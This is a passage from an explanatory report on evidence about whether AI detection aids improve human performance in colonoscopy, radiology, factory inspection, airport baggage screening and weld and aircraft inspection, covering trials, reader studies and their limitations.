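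Ladabaum and colleagues suggest doctors may have dismissed correct alerts or ignored polyps the AI had not marked. Most worryingly, they suggest doctors may have exposed the bowel wall less carefully because they trusted the AI to catch what they missed. This could cancel out the benefit, because the AI can't mark a polyp that the camera never shows.

But the study was too small to rule out the benefit seen in the trials. With five other Stanford units that had no AI as the comparison, the odds of finding an adenoma were 1.14 times as high with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.56). That interval includes the odds ratio of about 1.4 from the pooled trials.

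Randomised trials in everyday settings have also given mixed results. In five German outpatient centres, doctors with more than ten years' experience found adenomas in 34.5% of patients when using AI and 32.9% without it, according to *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, Maas and colleagues found no significant difference among 497 patients in Europe and Canada. But The Hospitalist (2025) reports that doctors in the British COLO-DETECT trial found more adenomas with AI in routine practice.

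A much larger American study found a clear gain. Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, randomly selected facilities of the Veterans Health Administration, which treats former members of the US armed forces, to receive AI. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* gives the results for more than 334,000 colonoscopies:

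| | Adenoma detection rate before | Adenoma detection rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 42 facilities that received AI | 50.7% | 54.9% |
| 97 facilities that did not | 51.8% | 51.1% |

The facilities with AI gained 4.9 percentage points relative to the others, compared with eight points in the pooled trials. Part of the difference may be because the study measured the effect of having AI available, and doctors could leave it off. In a survey, about three-quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies.

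The facilities with AI did not find significantly more cancers or sessile serrated lesions, growths that are harder to see than most adenomas and can also turn into cancer. The researchers had no data on polyp size, so they couldn't tell how many of the extra adenomas were large enough to worry about.

### Are the extra polyps worth removing?

Doctors remove adenomas to prevent cancer, but most small ones would never become cancer. An expert who advised NICE, the body that assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, estimated that less than 0.1% of polyps under 5 millimetres become cancer. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) concludes that the extra adenomas found with AI are mostly smaller ones.

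People with traces of blood in their stool are more likely to have advanced growths, so they should be a good group for testing whether AI helps. One trial randomly assigned 3,213 people with a positive stool test to colonoscopy with or without AI. Doctors found advanced growths in 34.8% of patients examined with AI and 34.6% of those examined without it, according to HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate*.

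In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested AI in Taiwan with doctors who already had high detection rates. Among 1,356 participants, AI significantly increased adenoma detection only in those with a positive stool test, and the additional adenomas were mostly tiny. Under American guidelines, finding them would lead to more frequent follow-up.

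No trial has yet followed patients long enough to count the cancers prevented. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports that, in American health records, bowel cancers diagnosed between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy fell from 0.21% of patients in 2015–2019 to 0.11% in 2022–2025. But the study compared a period before AI was common with a later one, without recording who had AI. Other aspects of care improved too, and the lead researcher says the data do not show causation. Patients examined in 2024 or 2025 also had less than 36 months of follow-up when the results appeared in spring 2026, which would lower the later figure unless the researchers corrected for it.

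Researchers have instead used a model to estimate the effect on cancer. Bretthauer and colleagues give its results for 10,000 patients aged 60 to 69, followed for ten years:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 |
| Patients needing follow-up | 2,645 | 3,280 |

By these estimates, 58 more people would need follow-up for each cancer prevented. The increase in follow-up is fairly certain, but the benefit is not. The confidence interval for cancers runs from 35 fewer to 17 more.

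The model also assumes that a higher detection rate protects patients as much when it comes from AI as when it comes from a better doctor. The experts who advised NICE doubt this. Before AI, patients of doctors with high detection rates had fewer cancers later, probably because those doctors exposed more of the bowel wall. This reveals hidden polyps of every size, whereas AI mainly helps doctors notice small polyps that were already on the screen. The same rise in the detection rate might therefore prevent fewer cancers when it comes from AI.

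A panel convened by the *BMJ*, a medical journal, recommended against using AI in colonoscopy. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation for or against it, although both groups had worked on the same evidence review, according to The Hospitalist (2025). The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy also used the *BMJ* panel's evidence, but its panel voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favour of AI.

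The disagreement is mainly about values. The European panel chose between two statements, both of which described the benefits as uncertain. The one in favour gave more weight to the chance of avoiding cancer, and the one against gave more weight to avoiding extra colonoscopies, anxiety and the removal of harmless growths. A patient who dreads colonoscopies might reasonably choose differently from one whose parent died of bowel cancer.

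NICE allows the NHS to use six AI products for four years while the companies collect evidence on the size and type of the extra polyps found with AI and on cancers diagnosed after colonoscopy. It estimates that each product has only about a 50% chance of being cost-effective. Its committee also discussed whether doctors might lose skill by relying on AI, but found the existing studies too weak for strong conclusions.

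### Lung cancer and prostate scans

A chest X-ray, CT or MRI scan is complete before anyone reads it, so researchers can compare AI alone, a radiologist alone, and the two together. Many studies make only part of that comparison. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford review, covers 34 reader studies in which radiologists and other clinicians looked for cancer with and without AI. Sixteen were about lung cancer and only two about prostate cancer.

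| | Studies pooled | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer on chest X-ray | 7 | 55% | 62% | 90% | 91% |
| Lung cancer on CT | 4 | 78% | 89% | 72% | 77% |
| Various cancers on MRI | 5 | 71% | 87% | 78% | 80% |
| All scans and cancers | 23 | 67% | 79% | 82% | 87% |

Readers with AI found more cancers on every kind of scan without raising more false alarms. But the studies differed so much that Zhao and colleagues do not consider the overall improvement statistically significant. The gain in sensitivity on MRI was significant.

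Ueda and colleagues in Japan ran the chest X-ray study with the most readers. Eighteen people looked for lung cancers that surgery later confirmed. With AI, the sensitivity of readers with less than five years' experience rose to about the level of those with ten years or more.

The evidence on prostate cancer is thinner. In both studies, radiologists rated suspicious areas on PI-RADS, the standard scale for prostate MRI. In the study by Mehralivand and colleagues, the software drew boxes around areas where it calculated a high probability of cancer. The researchers checked the radiologists' answers against laboratory examination of prostates that surgeons had removed. The pooled MRI figures combine several cancers, so they don't measure how much AI helps with prostate cancer.

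The review can't show complementarity for any of these scans, because it compares readers using AI with readers working without it, but not with AI alone. A reader who finds 89% of lung cancers on CT with AI and 78% without it has improved, but the AI alone might have found 85% or 95%.

Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, argues in Knowable Magazine that people should still be able to improve on the results of an AI that is more accurate than they are. He imagines an AI that finds 95% of the nodules on chest CT scans and radiologists who find 90%, and says the radiologists would catch some of the 5% that the AI missed. That is plausible, but the pair will find more than the AI alone only if the radiologists add more nodules than they wrongly reject. Out of 100 nodules, if they add three of the five the AI missed but reject four of the 95 it found, the pair finds 94, one fewer than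 the AI alone.

### From reader studies to hospitals

If the review's CT figures held in practice, then among 10,000 people, 100 of them with lung cancer, radiologists with AI would find 11 more cancers and raise about 500 fewer false alarms. A hospital is unlikely to get exactly this result, because reading a test set differs from ordinary work in several ways.

The most obvious difference is the proportion of patients with cancer, which averaged 49% in the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed. One study of oesophageal cancer used 48 normal scans and 52 with cancers that the hospital's radiologists had initially missed. Readers search differently when they expect cancer in half the scans than when they expect it in one in a hundred.

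This difference could make AI look less useful than it is, because readers may miss fewer cancers in a test than at work, as they did in the American mammography experiment.

Other differences could make AI look more useful than it is. A radiologist at work can often consult earlier scans and the patient's history, which may already contain some of the information an AI adds in a reader study. Accepting a false alarm in a study also doesn't lead to a biopsy, so readers may accept the AI's suggestions more readily than they would with a real patient.

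The order of reading can also favour AI. In many of the studies, readers saw the scans first without AI and later with it, and may have remembered some of them. Zhao and colleagues had concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies, mostly for reasons like this. When they left out studies that had no gap between the two readings or did not describe the order, sensitivity still rose from 61% to 74% with AI, so memory alone seems unlikely to explain the gain.

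Most of the studies were also small, with a median of five or six readers and about 160 images.

In tests limited to finding blood clots on lung scans, AI systems and radiologists do about equally well. In practice, the radiologist must also check the scan for pneumonia, tumours, broken ribs and a torn aorta, which software built to find clots ignores. A test that measures only clot detection therefore can't show whether radiologists who use the software get better or worse at finding everything else.

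### Which tasks benefit most?

AI seems to help doctors notice polyps more than it helps them judge whether polyps are harmless. Some colonoscopy products also make this judgment, so that the doctor could leave a harmless polyp in place or remove and discard it without a laboratory test. Downes and colleagues found that in some studies this function made doctors better at recognising polyps that could become cancer, but in others it made them worse or had no clear effect. NICE allows the function only in research. A doctor who is unsure about a polyp has to decide whether the AI's judgment is better than their own, while catching an overlooked polyp takes only a prompt to look again.

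It also helps if the doctor can check an alert immediately. During a colonoscopy, the doctor can rinse the spot and look at it from another angle within seconds. According to GI & Hepatology News, half of the doctors in the Veterans survey thought the AI raised too many false alarms, yet they did not remove more harmless tissue or take longer over the examination. A radiologist who wants to check a mark on a mammogram may have to recall the woman for more tests.

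Less experienced readers often gain more from AI, but not always. In the Oxford review, AI raised sensitivity from 62% to 77% for readers with less than five years' experience and from 77% to 85% for those with ten years or more. In one of the studies, AI raised specificity from 48% to 96% for two general radiologists judging whether tumours of the nose and sinuses had spread towards the eye, which specialists usually do. But in the Veterans study, the adenoma detection rate rose by a similar amount among doctors at every level, including those who had already found adenomas in more than 65% of patients.

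The AI must also be good at finding the most dangerous growths. Ladabaum and colleagues noted in 2023 that developers had not trained existing colonoscopy systems on subtle, high-risk growths. An AI trained mostly on ordinary polyps can raise the detection rate considerably while leaving doctors just as likely to miss a dangerous growth that looks like normal bowel.

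## Does AI support help inspectors find defects in factories?

How much AI can add on a production line depends on how many defects inspectors find without it. The typical error rate of 20% to 30% is not quite the share of defects that inspectors miss, though people often quote it that way.

### Inspectors without AI

Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* describes an experiment in which 82 inspectors from the American nuclear weapons industry examined 140 precision parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly more than the 80% that See gives as the industry average, but also 35% of the good ones. Their balanced accuracy was therefore 75%.

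Such a high rate of false rejects is unusual. Inspectors in manufacturing generally miss defects much more often than they reject sound items, according to See and colleagues. People who check nuclear weapons parts may reject anything doubtful, which would raise both figures.

See and colleagues take the 20% to 30% figure from a 1975 publication by Drury and Fox, and they describe it as an error rate, which can include false rejects as well as misses. *DVQI* (2023), which introduces an inspection product from the company DarwinAI, attributes the figure to a study by Sandia National Laboratories, where See works. But Sandia reviewed the existing research in 2012 and did not begin its own experiment until 2013, according to See's briefing *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014). In that experiment, inspectors missed 15% of defective parts.

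Inspectors' error rates vary widely by task. See and colleagues cite rates as low as one in 1,000 for very simple tasks, but inspectors who look for surface flaws with a penetrating liquid find only about half of them. Inspectors must search for possible defects and then decide whether each one is real, and they are worse at searching. An AI that points to the right place could therefore help them with the search.

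### A machine first, then a person

On the circuit-board lines described earlier, a machine inspects everything and people re-check only what it rejects. The line stops a defect only if the machine and the operator both call it a defect:

share of defects stopped = machine's sensitivity × operator's sensitivity on the items the machine rejects

Suppose a camera checks 100,000 solder joints, of which 50 are bad. It rejects 49 of the bad joints and 4,850 good ones, so 99% of its alarms are false. The operator recognises 85% of the real defects and 98% of the false alarms.

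| | Defects stopped | Defects passed | Sound joints rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 49 | 1 | 4,850 |
| Camera, then operator | 42 | 8 | 97 |

The operator saves 4,753 sound joints but passes seven defects that the camera had caught, in addition to the one that the camera missed.

Engineers can reduce the camera's misses by setting it to reject joints with only slight signs of a defect, but this sends even more sound joints to the operator. Real defects then make up a smaller share of what the operator sees. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so a more sensitive camera could lead the operator to miss more defects.

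Some manufacturers want to put an AI between the camera and the operator to dismiss false alarms automatically. Pfab and Rothering tested this on data from a real production line. They built several filters on the first half of the data, and two met their targets on average, including letting through no more than 1% of real defects. On five later batches, one of these two filters let through 5% to 9% of real defects and the other 10% to 15%, although both still dismissed roughly 40% to 80% of the false alarms.

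The data had changed over time, an example of distribution shift. The original test had not revealed the problem because its cases were drawn at random from the same period as the training data. A factory could also struggle to notice such a failure, since nobody looks at the boards that the filter clears. If the filter cleared 5,950 boards, ten of them defective, an inspector who re-checked a tenth of the cleared boards would find one defect on average.

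A filter can also seem more reliable than it is if judged only by the share of sound units it accepts. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* describes a semiconductor inspection system by Haddad and colleagues whose final stage accepted 99.44% of the sound units. However, 1.8% of the units it accepted were defective.

### The Siemens experiment

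An AI can also support a person who looks at every item. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested this with workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The 48 workers in the final sample had almost 14 years' experience on average. Each judged the same 200 images of circuit boards within 35 minutes. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing, wrong or faulty component.

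Next to each board, the workers saw a picture of a faultless one, as in their normal work. They also saw an AI score from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. The researchers randomly assigned 26 of the 48 workers to also see a heatmap that coloured the areas the AI flagged as possible defects.

The AI had learned only from images of boards without defects. It compared each new image with these and gave a low score to any that differed too much, so it could flag kinds of defect it had not been trained on. The heatmap showed where the image differed.

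| | Worker with score | Worker with score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Sensitivity | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Specificity (calculated from the rows above) | 95.2% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

The heatmap clearly made workers more accurate, and it did not slow them down. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

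Most of the gain came from following the AI when it was right. The AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. On the other 195, the average worker with a heatmap gave about ten more correct answers than the average worker without one. On the five boards the AI got wrong, the difference was only half an answer.

Nineteen of the 26 workers with a heatmap did better than the AI alone. On average, they did better because they raised fewer false alarms, rejecting fewer than one defect-free board each, while the AI rejected three. They found as many defects as the AI, 26 of 28, but not the same ones. Judging by the percentages, they caught nearly every defect the AI had missed but dismissed about two that it had flagged.

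On a line where people check only the boards the AI rejects, these workers would have looked at 29 boards instead of 200. If they had judged those boards in the same way, they would have found about 24 of the 28 defects, two fewer than the AI alone, and rejected almost no sound boards.

The workers' lead over the AI is also very small. If the AI had found one more defect, its balanced accuracy would have been 97.3%, higher than theirs. Defects were far more common in the experiment than in the workers' normal job, which may have made them more alert.

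Senoner and colleagues did not include a group of factory workers who inspected the boards without AI, because they wanted as many people as possible in the two groups they compared. The experiment therefore shows that workers do better with a heatmap than with a score alone, but not that they do better with either than without AI, so it can't establish complementarity in the strict sense.

Senoner and colleagues did include a group without AI when they repeated the task online with 430 members of the public:

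| | No AI | Score | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.4% | 81.4% | 87.6% | 95.6% |
| Sensitivity | 53.6% | 66.4% | 77.7% | 92.9% |

AI support made these people much more accurate, but they still did worse than the AI alone. With a heatmap, they were almost as accurate as experienced factory workers who had only the score.

### The same test with radiologists

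In the medical half of the study, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. They too saw either an AI score alone or the score with a heatmap. The AI again made five errors, two misses and three false alarms.

| | Radiologist with score | Radiologist with score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
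| Sensitivity | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Specificity (calculated from the rows above) | 67.8% | 77.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

The radiologists with heatmaps had a balanced accuracy 1.6 points higher than the AI's, but they were right on only about 79% of the X-rays, compared with the AI's 90%. They found about six of the seven abnormal X-rays, one more than the AI, and raised about ten false alarms, seven more than the AI. The 1.6-point lead means little because, with only seven abnormal X-rays, finding one more would have raised the AI's balanced accuracy by seven points.

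As in the factory, the heatmap made radiologists more likely to follow the AI when it was right. But radiologists with the heatmap overruled fewer of the AI's errors than those without it. The difference is only about a third of an X-ray per radiologist, which could be due to chance or to one unusual image.

The reference picture may explain why the heatmap worked better in the factory. Faultless boards of the same type look the same, so a worker can compare the coloured area with the same spot on the reference picture to see whether a component is missing. Senoner and colleagues point out that this is hardly possible with chest X-rays, because healthy chests can look very different from one another. A radiologist still has to decide whether a shadow in the coloured area is a lesion.

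The two heatmaps also showed different things. On the boards, the colours marked visible differences from a faultless product, which are themselves evidence of a defect. On the X-rays, they marked the areas that most influenced the AI's score, which showed the radiologist where to look but not what was wrong there.

### When the mark is in the wrong place

A mark can do harm if it draws attention away from the real defect. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tested this with images from a simulated chocolate factory. Each image showed 81 chocolate bars in a mould, at most one of them faulty. Participants had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty.

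Before each image, a message gave the AI's verdict. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the suspected fault. The researchers made up the AI's output to control its errors. In some cases, the AI correctly called the chocolate faulty, but the box was around a bar without a fault.

The table shows how often 30 participants, recruited through a university, gave the wrong answer in the harder of two experiments.

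| AI output | Share of images | Errors with message only | Errors with message and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detected, box in the right place | 47% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault detected, box in the wrong place | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault missed, no box | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Sound chocolate passed, no box | 23% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| False alarm, box on a sound bar | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Errors almost disappeared when the box was in the right place and nearly doubled when it was in the wrong place. The differences in the last three rows could be due to chance. Across all images, the box cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% and the average response time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds.

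The AI alone would have been wrong on 20% of the images, so participants with the box made fewer errors than the AI. As in the Siemens experiment, the improvement came from removing false alarms. Participants missed slightly more faults than the AI, about 17% compared with 15%.

Eye tracking suggests that the misplaced boxes did so much harm because they shortened participants' search for the real fault. Participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould when the box was in the wrong place, compared with 2.6 seconds when they saw no box. They looked at the real fault in 54% of images with a misplaced box, compared with 75% of images with no box. Many apparently checked the marked bar, saw that it was sound and concluded that the AI had raised a false alarm.

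In the easier experiment, also with 30 people, a misplaced box raised errors by 10 percentage points, compared with 25 in the harder one. Participants in the easier experiment could call up a picture of faultless chocolate, but many of the faults were also easier to see. Either or both could explain the smaller increase.

At the error rates in the harder experiment, boxes prevent more misses than they cause if the AI places them correctly for at least 45% of the faults it detects. A factory should still check which defects its system marks wrongly. If those defects are all of one kind, inspectors could repeatedly miss that kind.

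The design of the mark involves a similar trade-off. Müller and colleagues cite earlier research on medical images in which a solid circle around a suspicious area helped people find more tumours inside it than a dashed circle did, but made them miss more outside it.

### AI on working production lines

Reports from working factories often measure speed and the AI's accuracy, which do not show how many defects the people and the AI miss together. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a robot cell that checks kitchen hoods at the Silverline factory. Inspection time per hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds. The AI was about 85% accurate at detecting defects, and most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods.

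Operators also looked at the hood 82% less often during inspection. The paper's interpretation, that their visual workload was lighter, may well be right, but looking less often also gives them fewer chances to notice a defect that the AI has missed. To find out whether they miss more defects, the factory would need to inspect hoods with known defects under the old and new procedures and compare the results.

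A supplier's accuracy figure is of little use unless the supplier publishes which products it tested, how common defects were and who decided which items were defective. To show that its AI helps inspectors, the supplier also needs to report how they did on the same items without it. Comparing its result with the 1975 figure of 20% to 30% is not a substitute, because that figure comes from different tasks.

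Published research can have similar gaps. Pfab and Rothering examined four earlier studies of AI filters that screen out false alarms on circuit-board lines, and none had released its data or code. One of the four had adjusted its threshold until the filter missed no defects, apparently on the same data it used to report the result. A factory can't do that, because it has to choose its threshold before it knows which boards are defective.

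Manufacturers also worry about how AI will affect inspectors' skills. Drawing on two years of workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology suppliers, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) warn in *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* that workers who depend on AI may gradually lose the ability to question its decisions and diagnose faults. They propose software that shows how uncertain the AI is and records when inspectors overrule it, but they have not yet tested whether this preserves skill or catches more defects.

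## Does AI help in screening baggage and checking welds, aircraft and railways?

Airport screeners, weld inspectors and track inspectors look for rare threats or defects that can kill people if missed. The best evidence on how they use automated help comes from airports, because researchers there have run experiments with hundreds of professional screeners.

### Explosives alarms at the airport

At many airports, a screener has 15 seconds to decide whether the X-ray image of a bag shows a gun, a knife or a bomb. Some scanners have software that marks possible explosives with a red frame. An airport can let the screener decide whether to clear a marked bag or send it to a colleague for a search, or it can require a search of every marked bag.

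Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested screeners from two international airports without the software, with its advice, and with automatic searches of the bags it flagged. Automatic searches led to the best detection, with slightly more false alarms. The software's advice helped screeners with less than a year's experience find both complete bombs and bare explosives, which have no detonator or wires. It helped experienced screeners only with bare explosives, because they already found complete bombs well.

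Advice works less well partly because most alarms are false. *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), from the Swiss aviation security research centre CASRA, describes an experiment with three simulated versions of the software. The first resembled the systems then in use, the second raised fewer false alarms, and the third was like the first but was switched on for only a quarter of bags.

| Software | Explosives flagged by the software alone | False alarm rate of the software alone | Share of alarms that were real | Share of alarms screeners accepted |
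|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners accepted alarms about as often as alarms were real, but with the typical software they dismissed about half of the correct alarms for bare explosives. They still accepted a larger share of correct alarms than of false ones. They also dismissed most of the typical software's false alarms, so they sent about as many harmless bags to be searched as screeners using the other two versions.

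Screeners relied on the software much less for complete bombs. They found 79% to 88% of them, even with the version that flagged only 21% by itself.

At real checkpoints, an even smaller share of alarms is correct. CASRA estimates that explosives appear in 1% to 2% of images, and nearly all of these are tests. At 1.5%, about one in 16 of the typical software's alarms would be correct. Newer computed tomography scanners may flag at least 80% of explosives with a false alarm rate of 5%, but four in five of their alarms would still be false. CASRA therefore recommends that screeners send every flagged bag to be searched if fewer than half of the alarms are correct. It considers this feasible without extra staff if the software flags about 5% of bags, but not if it flags 20%.

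### When the bomb is hard to recognise

*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) tested how well 98 screeners detected bombs hidden inside laptops and other electronic devices. The simulated software flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and about 9% of harmless images. Some screeners saw the devices in separate trays, and others saw them inside packed bags.

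| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs with an alarm that screeners found | 58% | 46% |
| Bombs without an alarm that screeners found | 40% | 18% |
| All bombs found (calculated from the rows above) | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs flagged by the software alone | 75% | 75% |

A third group of screeners looked at devices in trays without the software and found fewer bombs than the group that had it. The software therefore helped, but screeners with it still found fewer bombs than the software alone flagged. No group examined packed bags without the software, so the experiment can't show whether it helped there.

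Screeners made the same two kinds of error as the radiologists in the studies. They dismissed many correct alarms and missed most of the bombs that had no alarm, especially in packed bags. Huegli and colleagues attribute these misses to over-reliance on the software, but bombs that are hard for software to detect may also be hard for people to detect.

Having a colleague search every bag or tray with an alarm would have prevented many of the misses. If those searches had found every bomb present, and the screeners had judged the other bags and trays as they did in the experiment, security would have found about 85% of the bombs in trays and 80% of those in bags. The share of harmless trays searched would have risen from about 9% to 17%, and the share of harmless bags from 3% to 12%.

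Screeners did much better in a later experiment with ordinary bombs, whose wires and detonators they had learned to recognise. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested software that again flagged 75% of the bombs, and screeners using it found 90% to 93%. Even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs that the software missed. No screeners worked without the software, so the experiment shows that screeners using the software found more bombs than the software alone, but not whether they found more than screeners alone would have.

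The 2025 experiment also tested misplaced alarms. The software looked only for explosives, but sometimes framed a harmless object in a bag that contained a knife. Screeners who encountered such alarms missed about eight percentage points more knives than those whose false alarms appeared only in harmless bags. As in the chocolate factory experiment, they may have stopped searching too early after seeing the frame. That may not fully explain the result, because a group that saw misplaced alarms with half of the knives missed about the same share of knives as a group that saw them with only a quarter. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners may find a mixture of error types harder to adapt to. Each group had only about 33 people, so chance could also have played a part.

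Newer software also looks for guns and knives. CASRA (2025) ran an eye-tracking experiment to test whether this software makes screeners search less carefully, but the centre was still analysing the data in June 2025.

People may also add less as the software improves. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested how well 18 students could tell images of subway bags with a forbidden item from images of bags without one. With a simple danger-or-safe alarm, students scored about 70% higher than the software alone when it was right on 70% of bags, but only 11% higher when it was right on 90%. Even that small gain is doubtful, because each level of accuracy had only six students and Zhou excluded a participant for being less accurate than the software, which makes the combined results of students and software look better.

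### Threats that exist only on the screen

Airports can't rely on real bombs to measure how well screeners detect them, so many use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener raises an alarm, the system immediately reveals whether it had inserted a threat. If it had, the screener checks the bag again without the inserted image, and if not, someone searches the bag.

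Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system inserted a threat into 2.9% of images, so a screener saw an average of 345 in six months. For a screener who finds 85% of them, that is enough to estimate the detection rate with a margin of error of about four percentage points. A radiologist would have only a handful of cases a year from which to estimate how often they catch an AI's misses.

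Screeners who did better on projected threats also tended to find more real prohibited items. In 1,184 covert tests at the airport, people tried to take such items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79% of them. By the study's estimate, a screener one standard deviation above average on projected threats would find about 85%. Elsewhere, baggage screeners have missed as many as 95% of targets, according to research cited in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

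Projected threats were easier to find than the objects in the covert tests. An earlier study found that about a third of projected images look unrealistic, and screeners may come to recognise images they have seen before. The share of projected threats that screeners detected rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better skill rather than familiarity with the images. The data also did not include false alarms, so a screener who rejected more bags would have appeared to improve.

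Projection is also meant to help screeners keep detecting threats by showing them threats more often. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out that it gives screeners feedback they would otherwise lack. But Buser and colleagues did not compare screeners with and without projection, so their study can't show how much it helps.

The European Union also tries to sustain detection by limiting screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image inspection. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which screeners kept up their performance for an hour, with or without breaks. In a four-month airport study, detection fell over time only when screeners had to inspect many images per minute.

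The scanners in the study of 1.2 million projected threats had no explosives-detection software, so the results measure screeners working without such software. An airport could use the same method to compare screeners with and without the software on the same projected threats. This would work only if the software analysed the inserted threats as it would real ones.

### Cracks in welds and aircraft parts

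Inspectors use X-rays, ultrasound and other methods to look for flaws inside a part without damaging it. Larger cracks are usually easier to find and more dangerous, so engineers describe an inspection by its probability-of-detection curve, which plots the chance of finding a flaw against its size.

They often summarise the curve by a90, the flaw size at which the chance of detection reaches 90%. To allow for the limited number of flaws in a test, they also calculate a90/95, the upper 95% confidence bound on a90. An inspector who finds 29 out of 29 cracks of the same size has shown a detection rate of at least 90% for that size with 95% confidence, because someone with a true rate of 90% would find all 29 less than 5% of the time. An inspector who misses one crack would have to find 45 out of 46 to show the same.

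Suppose an inspector's results follow this invented curve:

log odds of detection = −4 + 4 × crack depth in millimetres

At a depth of 1 millimetre, the log odds are zero, so the inspector has a 50% chance of finding the crack. The chance reaches 90% at about 1.55 millimetres. Suppose AI helps the inspector with small cracks but sometimes leaves a large, unusual one unmarked, and the inspector then misses it too.

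| Crack depth | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 12% | 35% |
| 1 mm | 50% | 75% |
| 1.5 mm | 88% | 92% |
| 2 mm | 98% | 96% |
| 3 mm | 99.97% | 97% |

The AI lowers a90 to about 1.4 millimetres, but it raises the chance of missing a 3-millimetre crack from about one in 3,000 to one in 33. If cracks of that size can destroy the part, the inspection has become more dangerous even though a90 has improved.

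In *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, Lindgren of the US Air Force Research Laboratory makes the same point about aircraft, that safety depends on the largest flaw an inspection could miss, not the smallest it can find. Lindgren warns that an AI trained on too few examples can occasionally be far off even when the data are clean. Realistic examples are hard to get because making parts with known flaws is expensive and engineers usually repair or replace a part before many flaws appear in service.

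Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, reduced the cost by simulating X-ray images of a weld with 105 cracks. Five inspectors each looked at every image twice, without AI. Detection varied noticeably between inspectors, but it varied more between cracks. Turning a very narrow crack by a few degrees relative to the X-ray beam can make it vanish from the image. An AI that reads the same image can't find such a crack either, just as colonoscopy software can't mark a polyp that the camera never shows.

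*Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) found that an AI system matched human inspectors on ultrasonic scans of welds. But the AI worked alone, so the result doesn't show how well inspectors would do with its help. The size of any benefit is unknown because published performance curves for the same inspectors with and without modern AI are hard to find.

The US Air Force has nevertheless used software to assist inspectors since 2004, when it deployed a system that researchers had validated with a probability-of-detection study. Another of its systems highlights suspicious areas in ultrasonic scans of composite wing and fuselage skins, which manufacturers have to inspect over their entire surface. An inspector then decides whether to reject the part. Lindgren describes the inspector as remaining "in the loop", but some of this software also screens out data with no sign of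 a flaw so that inspectors can concentrate on the rest. If inspectors don't look at the screened-out data, those areas pass inspection on the software's assessment alone.

### Fewer people checking American railway tracks

Automated track inspection uses instruments on a train to measure the shape of the track, including the distance between the rails. It differs from AI that reads images, but both raise the question of how much human inspection a machine can replace.

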